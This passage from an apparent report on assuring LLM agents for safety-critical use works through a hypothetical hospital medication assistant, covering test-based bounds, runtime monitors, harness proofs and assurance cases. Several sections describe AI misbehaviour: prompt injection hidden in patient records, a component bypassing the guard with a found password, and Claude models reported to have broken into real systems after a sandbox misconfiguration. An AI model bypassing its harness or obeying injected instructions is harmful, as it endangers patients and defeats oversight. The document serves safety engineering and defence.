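Common failures are much easier to rule out than rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful output are enough to reject a harm rate of one in 100. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, needs about 45 episodes with no failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

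Drug researchers use the same 3/N rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the hospital's 500 clean runs involved patients with poor kidney function, the bound for those patients is 5%, about eight times the bound for all patients.

### Very low failure rates

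Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

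Developers normally fix a fault when they find it, which restarts the count of clean runs. Reliability growth models are meant to use the earlier evidence by extrapolating from the improvement so far. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six successive versions of a program. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A hospital that edits the assistant's instructions after each violation would face the same problem if it relied on extrapolation.

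Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. The medication assistant is a slow system, but its tests are also slow because they call an LLM. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), 20 simulations took about 2 seconds without an LLM and 8,917 seconds with an LLM controlling one of the agents. At that speed, the three million runs needed for a bound of one in a million would take 42 years on one machine, or about two weeks on 1,000 machines. That is expensive but possible, while a bound of one in a billion would need 1,000 times as many runs.

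Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and redundant components, but even all the evidence combined was too weak to show that some real requirements had been met, often by several orders of magnitude. The standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

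In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test setup and the program that judges the results then matter more than the number of runs. If that program misses a tenth of violations at random, the hospital's bound rises only from 3/N to 3.3/N. But if it never recognizes one kind of violation, such as a duplicate order after a network failure, a billion clean runs would put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

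They also distinguish evidence about a failure rate from evidence that a program has no faults. A proof of the hospital's guard is the second kind. If the guard is correct and every order passes through it, the chance of a violation is zero over any number of runs. The remaining uncertainty is whether both conditions hold.

### Errors over a long run

A run goes wrong if any of its steps does. If each step is correct with probability 99.9% and steps are independent, a 100-step run has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of containing no errors. For a 1,000-step run, the chance is 37%. If p is the probability of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is also Butler and Finelli's formula for system failure. For fewer than one in a million 100-step runs to contain an error, p has to be below about one in 100 million.

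Errors at different steps are not independent in practice, but this can barely raise the chance of at least one error in a run. That chance is 9.5% under independence and can never exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is 10% here. It can be much lower. If the model makes an error in 10% of steps with one patient in 100 and no errors with anyone else, the average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of 100-step runs contain an error. The hospital would have fewer bad runs than the formula predicts, but they would all involve the same kind of patient.

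A more serious mistake is to measure the error rate on short runs and apply it to long ones. If the model becomes less reliable as its history grows, errors in long runs will be more likely than the formula predicts. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate also requires more testing, because testers must estimate it separately for each stage of a run. But an error does not always lead to a violation, since the orchestrator may correct it or a guard may block it.

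### Learning a Markov chain from traces

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for every move from one state to another. A program can learn one from traces by assigning each recorded step to one of a few abstract states, counting the moves between states and converting the counts into probabilities. It can then calculate the chance of reaching a violation.

The medication assistant can use the three states of its property automaton. Imagine that the hospital runs it without a guard in a simulation, where unapproved orders harm nobody, and records these moves:

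| From | To no valid approval | To current dose approved | To violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid approval | 4,194 | 1,800 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Current dose approved | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0 | 4,000 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities of 0.699, 0.3 and 0.001 for the first row, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for the second. Let *x*(*k*) be the chance of a violation within *k* further steps when there is no valid approval, and *y*(*k*) the chance when there is one. Then

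*x*(*k*) = 0.001 + 0.699*x*(*k* − 1) + 0.3*y*(*k* − 1)

*y*(*k*) = 0.4*x*(*k* − 1) + 0.6*y*(*k* − 1)

with *x*(0) = *y*(0) = 0. After one step, *x* is 0.1%. After two, it is 0.17%, and after ten, it is 0.63%. The ten-step result has a simple interpretation: the assistant is expected to take about 6.3 of its ten steps from "no valid approval", and each of them has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule.

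The hospital could have estimated the ten-step rate directly by counting violations in ten-step runs. The chain can also estimate the chance of a violation for other run lengths, such as 2.9% for 50 steps, and for a run already under way. But the estimated probability of 0.001 is based on only six violations, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.0004 to 0.0022. The ten-step chance could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.4%, even if everything else in the chain is exact.

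A chain can also estimate rates too low to observe directly. If a violation requires two consecutive events that each occur once in 1,000 opportunities, several thousand opportunities for each are enough to estimate both rates, and multiplying the rates gives one in a million. This avoids millions of runs, but the estimate is too low if the second event is more likely after the first. For example, if both tend to happen when the hospital's network is overloaded, the true rate could be far higher.

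The same assumption can hide danger in the three-state chain. Its "no valid approval" state covers both runs that never had an approval and runs in which a recalculation cancelled one. Suppose all six violations came from 300 steps taken after a cancelled approval. The risk per step would then be 2% for patients like the kidney patient and zero for the others, but the chain assigns 0.1% to everyone.

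### ProbGuard

ProbGuard (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned chain to predict violations during a run. A domain expert chooses the yes-or-no facts that define the chain's states. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than the limit. These three facts give at most eight states.

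ProbGuard estimates the chance of each move between states from recorded runs. A move that never occurred might still be possible, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. In the medication example, if no violation had occurred in the 6,000 steps without an approval, the estimated chance per step would be 1/6,003 instead of zero. That figure comes from the added count, so it isn't a measured rate.

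During a run, ProbGuard looks up the current state and computes the probability that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
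| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent led to about half as many unsafe runs as stopping it at the lowest threshold, with nearly the same completion rate. But a 14% unsafe rate is still very high, and the agent was free to ignore the warning.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator controlled by neural networks and ordinary code, with no LLM. It predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of the scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. One of these warnings came only 0.01 seconds before, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to run. At 0.5, some warnings came earlier, but 75% of safe drives set off a false alarm, and at 0.7 all of them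 did.

Computing a probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision on the household tasks. Calculating the probabilities for all states in advance cut this to 5–8 milliseconds for small chains and kept it below 50 milliseconds for 32 states, much less time than an LLM needs.

ProbGuard also bounds its sampling error. With enough traces, its estimated probability is within a chosen distance of the true one, with a chosen confidence. For an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the simplest version requires 185 to 1,016 traces. A stronger version, which covers many properties at once, requires 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks and an impractical number for driving. The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so the bound does not apply to their results. An error of ten percentage points is also much too large for a hospital that wants a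 violation rate of one in a million.

Even with enough traces, the bound assumes that the chosen states include everything that affects the next move. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover errors from a poor choice of states. For the hospital's approval rule, a guard that blocks the order is simpler and more reliable than prediction. Prediction could be more useful for the automatic pump, where the last chance to intervene comes before anything has visibly gone wrong.

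### Testing whether the chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds a check of the Markov assumption. Its program, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states automatically and learns a chain in which every run ends in success or failure. If the table *Q* holds the probabilities of moves between the other states and the list *r* holds the chance of moving from each of them to success, the chance of success within *d* steps is the starting state's entry in

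(*I* + *Q* + *Q*² + … + *Q*ᵈ⁻¹)*r*

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is the medication calculation in general form: the sum counts the expected visits to each state, and *r* gives the chance of success after each visit.

Before anyone uses the result, the chain has to pass two tests:

- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the predicted number of steps to success with the number in the recorded runs. The chain fails if the two distributions differ significantly.
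- The Akaike information criterion compares the chain with one that also remembers the previous state. The simpler chain fails if the extra memory improves the predictions by more than its added complexity costs.

The second test catches errors that the first misses. On 15 artificial sets of traces in which the next step depended on the previous two states, the first test rejected none of the simple chains and the second rejected all of them. Both tests accepted every simple chain on 30 sets from true Markov chains.

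In the main experiment, TraceToChain learned from 200 traces for each of seven simulated agents and predicted the success rates of 200 others. The largest error at any run length was 5.3 percentage points. Artificial Markov chains generated these traces, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when there is one. Whether real orchestrators behave like Markov chains remains untested.

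Passing both tests would also be weak evidence about the hospital's rare violations. The first test measures when runs succeed, and a few unapproved orders in thousands of runs would barely change that. The second covers one extra step back, so it might detect that orders right after a cancelled approval are unusually risky, but not if the assistant usually messages the ward in between.

### Asking the LLM in every state

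If the states and the outside probabilities are known, a program can query the LLM instead of estimating its choices from traces. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* does this with the procedure described earlier, and its results are exact for the model and prompts tested. On a 16-square frozen lake where the agent often slips, four small LLMs fell into the water with 96–98% probability, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A fifth LLM never fell in, but it could reach only four squares, and the goal was not one of them.

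Querying the LLM takes most of the time. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a small model that reasons at length, needed more than four hours for the lake's 17 states and had not finished a simplified stock market after five hours.

Because an orchestrator bases its choices on its whole history, the program would have to query it once for each history instead of once per state. If the LLM always makes the same choice given the same history, but every call has two possible outcomes, a ten-step run has 1,023 histories to query, and a 50-step run has about 10¹⁵. Different patient records and tool results would multiply these numbers.

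To cover an orchestrator that samples its replies, the program would also need the probability of each reply, which the software used in the study did not provide. As a compromise, Dantas and colleagues suggest learning a chain from an agent's traces and checking it against rules such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". This reintroduces the sampling errors of learned chains.

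### A bound on failures among routed queries

Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold for future ones, without modelling the LLM. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) uses such a threshold to decide whether a question goes to a cheap model or an expensive one. A failure here means the cheap model answers wrongly when the expensive one would have been right, which is a loss of quality rather than a breach of a safety rule.

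The method has three steps:

1. A small classifier reads the question and estimates how likely it is that the cheap model can safely handle it.
2. For each possible threshold, the program counts the failures among past questions that score above it and calculates an upper bound on their failure rate.
3. It selects the lowest threshold at which this bound is within the limit. If there is none, every question goes to the expensive model.

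The conformal method guarantees, with 90% confidence in the tests, that the failure rate among questions sent to the cheap model stays within a set limit. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 30%, it sent 37% of questions to the cheap model, and 28.0% of those failed. A threshold chosen only to meet the limit on past data sent 60% to the cheap model, but 31.7% of those failed. On general-knowledge questions with a limit of 20%, the conformal method sent 90% to the cheap model, 19.1% of those failed, and the cost fell by 87%.

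A poor classifier sends fewer questions to the cheap model but doesn't affect the guarantee. However, trying many thresholds gives a bad threshold more chances to pass by luck, so the guarantee also relies on the assumption that the failure rate falls as the threshold rises. This assumption held at more than 99% of the steps the researchers checked, and they mention a stricter search that doesn't need it.

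The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that past and future cases are equally likely to have occurred in any order. A change in the mix of patients would break this assumption. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which learns rules for intervening in agents' runs, makes a similar assumption about whole runs.

A hospital could use such a gate to choose which requests go to the assistant and which go straight to a doctor. The limit would apply to the average request, so one group of patients could still have a much higher failure rate. The gate would also need as much data as any other estimate. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 2,300 past cases above the threshold, even if none of them failed, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about 2.3 million.

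### What makes an estimate wrong

Repeated runs on the same patients can look like far more evidence than they are. Suppose the hospital tests 500 simulated patients 6,000 times each, for three million runs, and the assistant always breaks the rule for one kind of patient that makes up 0.1% of admissions. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 is of this kind. All three million runs would then be clean, and using three million as N in the 3/N formula would give a bound of one in a million when the true rate is one in 1,000. N should be 500 here because the violations depend on the patient, and repeated runs don't add new patients.

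*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a way to check whether repeated runs on the same patient are independent. If they are, and 90% of runs succeed, all five runs on a patient should succeed 59% of the time. If the observed figure is closer to 90%, success depends mostly on the patient, and repeating runs on the same patient adds little information.

Zero results published by AI developers need the same care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic's from a count of tasks with up to 30 attempts each, and Google's Gemini results from challenges that allowed 5 to 30 attempts each. None of these numbers can be used as N in the formula. A 0% reported without the total number of runs might not mean zero violations, since four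 violations in 1,000 runs also round to 0%.

Ordinary tests may never reach rare situations, so importance sampling tries to reach them on purpose. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this with language models altered to misbehave more often. Each violation then counts for less, in proportion to how much likelier the alteration made it. If the altered model breaks the rule once in 100 runs instead of once in a million, 10,000 runs produce about 100 violations. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a violation, for a total of 0.01. Dividing that by the 10,000 runs gives an estimated rate of one in a million.

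This works only if the altered model produces every important kind of violation. If it often skips the first approval but almost never the second, the estimate will probably leave out the kidney patient's case and be too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier estimators of rare LLM behaviour for giving no guarantee of accuracy.

An estimate holds only for the model version and instructions it was measured with, so frequent updates limit how low the bound can go. If the hospital changed models every 90 days, it would collect 45,000 runs on each one. Even if those runs were independent and none contained a violation, the bound would not fall below one in 15,000 before the next change.

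Attackers are even harder to account for because they choose their inputs. Suppose a phrase that makes the assistant attempt an unapproved order appears by chance in one patient record in ten million. Random tests will probably miss it, and the estimated violation rate for ordinary patients may still be accurate. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every record they can edit, and then the violation rate depends on whether the guard blocks the order.

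## What can go wrong when the proof is correct?

A guard with a correct proof can still let a dangerous order through, because the proof is about a formal model of the hospital and the patient is in the real one. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which a proof about the formal model also covers the running system:

1. The formal model starts in the state that the real system is in.
2. Every call and every outside event changes the formal model in a way that matches its real effect.
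3. The forbidden states include every real hazard.
4. No consequential action bypasses the harness, and no outside event goes unreported.

If all four hold and the supervisor is safe in the formal model, the real system never reaches an unsafe state. Gu and Zhu prove this by induction. They show that at the start the formal model matches reality and is in a state the supervisor can allow, and that every step keeps both of these true.

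The formal model matches reality at the start because the starting states match. Since nothing bypasses the harness or goes unreported, every later step is a permitted call, a recorded outside event or an internal step such as the LLM's reasoning. A permitted call leads to another state that the supervisor can allow. So does an outside event, because the supervisor already avoids states from which such an event could cause a violation. An internal step leaves the formal model unchanged. The formal model therefore still matches reality after every step and never enters a forbidden state. Because the forbidden states include every real hazard, the hospital stays safe.

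Each step of this argument relies on the formal model having matched the real system at the step before, so an early error can undermine all the later steps. If the harness records an approval that nobody gave, the formal model stays wrong until an order or a recalculation clears the approval.

### A wrong starting state

Suppose the pharmacist approves 10 mg and the calculator then changes the dose to 5 mg. The harness saves the new dose but crashes before it clears the approval. When it restarts, it loads the 5 mg dose with the status "current dose approved". Every check after the restart works correctly, but the first order still goes out with a dose that no pharmacist has seen.

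The hospital can prevent this by always restarting with "no valid approval", although this means occasionally repeating a request to the pharmacist. The two-step pump has no such safe default. If the harness treats the pump as empty when it still holds a dose prepared for someone else, the next release could give a patient the wrong drug, so the harness has to check what the pump contains.

### Calls and events that the harness misreads

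Gu and Zhu think errors are most likely in the interface, which matches the LLM's text to a step in the formal model. In their example, the interface treats a command to delete a live database as one to delete a test copy.

The harness can misread outcomes in the same way. Suppose the pharmacist answers a request for 10 mg with "OK, but only 5 mg", and the harness searches for the word "OK" and records an acceptance. The order for 10 mg then passes every check. Giving the pharmacist two buttons instead of a free-text field would prevent this particular error.

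A component may also do more than the formal model describes. If a software update makes the record lookup adjust the dose whenever it finds a new weight, the dose can change after the approval without any call to the calculator. In the formal model, a lookup can't change the dose, so the old approval stays valid. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the hospital's software.

Timing causes further mismatches. Suppose two branches of the assistant propose an order at the same moment and the harness checks both before it updates the approval. Both pass, so one approval covers two orders. Gu and Zhu therefore require the harness to handle calls and events one at a time. A permitted call and its update to the formal model must take effect together, with no outside event in between, and the harness must record an event only after it has happened.

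### Proving the harness code

Many of these errors are faults in ordinary software, so engineers can try to prove that the harness code is correct. Such proofs used to take experts years, which was too long for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program, Rocq, checked them.

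The proven properties are narrower than the correctness of a whole library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 MB, in a modelled version of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They apply to 239 entry points, the places where existing test programs call the libraries.

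A harness that never crashes can still write an unapproved order. The hospital could write its rule as an assertion, a condition that the programmer expects always to hold. The assertion would be that the current dose has a valid approval whenever the code reaches the order writer. A proof that no assertion fails would then prove the rule for the code itself. However, the proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") notes. The double order came from handling two branches at once, and a harness that does this may not be single-threaded.

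Formally modeling harness code is useful even without a complete proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 formalized the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on timing). They call this a good way to find bugs, but note that a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification.

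Even specialists find it hard to keep a proof consistent with the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a program that proves which language model produced a given reply. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and its developers do not promise that all three agree. But they wrote two versions of the program that checks these proofs, a slow one with a formal proof and a fast one for daily use, and the two agreed on every test. A hospital could compare its guard with a slow, proved version in the same way, although the tests could miss cases where the two differ.

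A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which translates the source into machine instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers in another Anthropic project found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem do not depend on a compiler because they apply to the compiled code.

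The same bug tests suggest that finding bugs through proofs depends heavily on having the right rule. Researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on software with 21 known logic bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. Claude attempted informal proofs of correctness and found all 21 bugs when given the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

### Rules with the wrong meaning

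Hospital staff do not usually write temporal logic, so an LLM might translate their rule into it. If the formal rule does not mean what the staff intended, the forbidden states will leave out a real hazard and the harness will enforce the wrong rule.

Dantas and colleagues call this translation step the bottleneck of the whole field, because on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a planning language were correct. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested LLMs on translating descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A translation counted as correct only if it described the same starting situation and goal as a reference version, whatever the wording.

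Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that some plan could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task.

These figures are a poor estimate of how often a current LLM would get a safety rule wrong. The models date from 2024, and the benchmark contains no safety rules. In many of the errors, the models gave objects types, such as "block" or "room", that the supplied definitions did not have. Scores rose a good deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored these types.

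The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% still matters, because a well-formed wrong rule is worse than a malformed one, which a program rejects at once. The program accepts the well-formed rule, and the model checker then produces a valid proof of something the hospital didn't ask for. Suppose the staff want no order after a refusal until the pharmacist approves again. The LLM writes a rule about an event called "refusal", but the harness records refusals as "approval declined". No trace can break that rule, so the search reports no violations even if the assistant orders every dose the pharmacist refuses. Running the rule on one trace that should break it would expose the mistake.

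Newer results are much better. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, many of them from video-game testing, and the models translated 92% to 96% correctly. Better models may not explain the whole improvement, because *Planetarium* also required models to translate the starting situation, which made its task harder in that respect.

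Half of the 90 goals had no correct translation, for example because they were ambiguous or the supplied definitions lacked the necessary terms, so the right answer was to decline. Each LLM still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45, or 4% to 9%. In a hospital, the staff might ask that the nurse be comfortable with the dose before the assistant orders it. The formal model has no event for the nurse's being comfortable, and an LLM might write a rule that requires only a message to the ward.

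Balyo and colleagues reduced the number of invented goals by telling the models that they could decline and giving examples of reasons to do so. They also reduced errors by asking for short, simple goals and by leaving long lists of starting facts out of the prompt. They do not report how much each change helped.

ScienceToStartup reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications of ordinary programs for 98.8% of problems, and that 81.3% also passed a stricter automatic score. The gap illustrates that it can be hard even to decide whether two specifications mean the same thing.

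### Harm from permitted steps

A rule about the sequence of steps does not check whether the data in those steps is correct. Suppose a baby weighs 7 kg, but a typing error puts 70 kg in the record. At 1 mg per kilogram, the calculator returns 70 mg instead of 7 mg. The pharmacist misses the error and approves the dose, and the assistant writes the order. The trace is *lookup, recalculation, approval, order*, as the hospital's rule requires.

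The hospital could add a second rule forbidding any dose above 2 mg per kilogram. The order would pass again, because the rule would use the same record, which lists the patient's weight as 70 kg, and 70 mg is a normal dose at that weight. A maximum based on the patient's age would catch the order, provided the date of birth is right. Each added rule covers one more hazard but depends on another piece of data being correct.

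An attacker can also exploit permitted steps. Gu and Zhu's guarantee does not cover what they call approval laundering, in which a human approves something malicious. A hidden instruction in the record might lead the orchestrator to leave an allergy out of its summary for the pharmacist, who then approves a dose they would otherwise have refused. The guarantee also does not cover private data that leaves in a permitted message. The notifier needs no approval, so a message reading "give 5 mg now" could lead a nurse to give a drug that nobody ordered.

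### Safe components that are unsafe together

Suppose two copies of the assistant treat the same patient, one for an infection and one for a heart condition. Both check for interactions at 10:00, when neither new drug is in the record. Both get a pharmacist's approval and write their orders at 10:05, but the two drugs are dangerous together. Each copy followed all its rules, and a separate proof for each would succeed, because the forbidden state exists only in a formal model of the patient's whole treatment.

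Settings in ordinary software can also weaken security when combined. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study of 25 projects that found 61 combinations that weakened the protection before a user logs in. In one program, one setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate, and another was meant only to delay that check. Together they switched the check off, and nobody noticed for more than 20 years.

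LLM agents can be unsafe together for reasons unrelated to their settings. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Jones and colleagues that attackers can combine two individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither completes reliably alone. In the paper's own experiments, which had no attacker, either one agent or a team of nine was asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same LLM. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

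Teams often made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A safety test of a single agent therefore gives little idea of how a team of the same agents will behave.

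Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, with each programmer keeping to its own part. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents, noticed missed cases less often and, when they did, were less likely to try to fix the problem. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task.

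The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the whole program, with the ability to change any file. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other LLMs may behave differently.

The two medication assistants need something similar, since neither is responsible for the patient's whole treatment. One option is to pass both assistants' orders through a single harness with a rule about drug combinations. Another is to keep two harnesses and report each assistant's orders to the other as outside events, which works only if the reports arrive in time.

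### Bypasses and missing reports

The harness can't block an action that never reaches it. Suppose the interaction checker can run its own code and finds the password for the order database in a configuration file. It can then insert an order directly, and the harness records only an interaction check. Gu and Zhu recommend a sandbox that cuts components off from everything they don't need, and a trusted program that alone holds the passwords.

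Somebody has to configure the sandbox correctly. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

Outside events are harder to secure than actions, because a sandbox cannot ensure that they are reported. The harness receives the result of each call it makes, and it can require approvals to be entered on its own screen. For all other events, it depends on reports from people or other systems.

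Suppose the two-step pump has prepared a potassium infusion and the laboratory finds that the patient's potassium is already too high. A technician phones the ward at once but enters the result in the computer ten minutes later. During those ten minutes, the assistant proposes the release. The harness has no record of a dangerous result, so the supervisor permits the release.

Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source just before such a step. Here, it would ask the laboratory's computer for the latest result. That would help if a message between the two systems had been delayed, but not while the result has been reported only by phone. The harness's alarm for events that the formal model doesn't allow would not help either, because a late potassium result looks like any other. When the result arrives, after the pump has given the drug, the harness records it without raising an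 alarm.

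## What would justify using such a system where lives depend on it?

A hospital could justify using the medication assistant with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes an assurance case as claims about what must hold, evidence about the system, and an argument connecting the two. The argument is easy to neglect. If the hospital claims that the assistant is safe on the ward and its evidence is five hundred clean test runs, someone still has to explain why the simulated patients are enough like the real ones for the results to apply.

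The top claim must state exactly what the hospital is promising. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says it should identify the model and system versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, who has authority over what, and the acceptable risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of such a claim for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp: the probability of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000, even if the agent is updated in that time.

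The hospital's top claim could be:

*On this ward, with the listed versions of the model, instructions, tools and harness, the chance that the assistant seriously harms a patient in the next 90 days is below 1 in 10,000.*

At 500 runs a day, the assistant completes 45,000 runs in 90 days, so the claim allows about one harmful run in 450 million. Supporting it by testing alone would take 1.35 billion clean runs, or 7,400 years of the ward's work. Most of the case therefore has to rest on the guard and the conditions under which it works.

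| Supporting claim | Evidence | Not yet supported |
|---|---|---|
| The guard permits no order without a valid approval | Product search of all 11 reachable pairs | – |
| The harness code enforces the guard | Code proof, scripted tests | Correct handling of simultaneous calls |
| No order bypasses the harness | Sandbox inspection, attempted break-ins | Absence of routes nobody has thought of |
| The harness's records match reality | Restart tests, comparison with pharmacy records | Prompt reporting of every test result |
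| Pharmacists refuse dangerous doses | Trials with planted errors | Vigilance after months of good proposals |
| Unfinished cases reach a doctor in time | Alarm tests, measured handover times | Handovers for rare kinds of patient |
| All of this stays true for 90 days | Locked versions, monitoring | Detection of slow changes |

If the top claim needs all seven supporting claims, their chances of being false can total no more than 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 70,000 each on average. The product search can meet that standard for the guard's design. But it is hard to see how anyone could show that a sandbox has less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of containing a hole, so the hospital would have to accept a weaker top claim or rely on expert judgment for part of the case.

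The RobotCorp case also records defeaters, which are facts that would undo a claim. For example, a database password in a file that the interaction checker can read would undo the claim that "no order bypasses the harness". Recording this defeater gives somebody something specific to look for. The RobotCorp case argues only that the company could make a case for deploying the agent once it has added the specified controls and gathered the evidence. The hospital would also have to do both before it could make such a case.

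Several pieces of evidence may also share a weakness. If one LLM translated the hospital's rule into temporal logic and also wrote the tests, a single misreading could put the same wrong rule in both the proof and the tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes.

### Checks at three different times

Some claims can't be checked before the run because the necessary facts don't exist yet. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build an argument on this point. They divide safety into three layers:

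| Layer | Earliest time of the check | Care robot | Medication assistant with a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Before the system observes the world | Reject a plan to enter a bedroom during rest hours | Reject a plan that leaves out the pharmacist |
| State of the world | After observation, before action | Skip a room where a clinical procedure is under way | Refuse to release potassium if the latest result is too high |
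| Physical behaviour | During the action | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor | Stop the pump if the flow is too fast |

Each layer has a contract, a guarantee that holds as long as an assumption is true. Each layer's guarantee establishes the assumption of the next. For example, the pump's flow control assumes that the pump holds an approved dose, so the earlier checks have to ensure that it does.

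The guarantees are probabilities. The chance that all three hold is given by the chain rule:

P(safe) = P(intent) × P(world | intent) × P(physical | intent and world)

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula is exact even if failures in different layers are related, but it needs conditional probabilities that are hard to measure. If only the separate probabilities are known, there is still a lower bound:

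P(safe) ≥ P(intent) + P(world) + P(physical) − 2

If three guarantees each hold 99% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 3%, so all three hold at least 97% of the time. Independent failures would raise that figure only to 97.03%. But 97% is far too low for the hospital, since up to 15 of its 500 daily runs could be unsafe on average. To keep the chance of any layer failing to one in a million, each layer can fail at most about once in three million runs.

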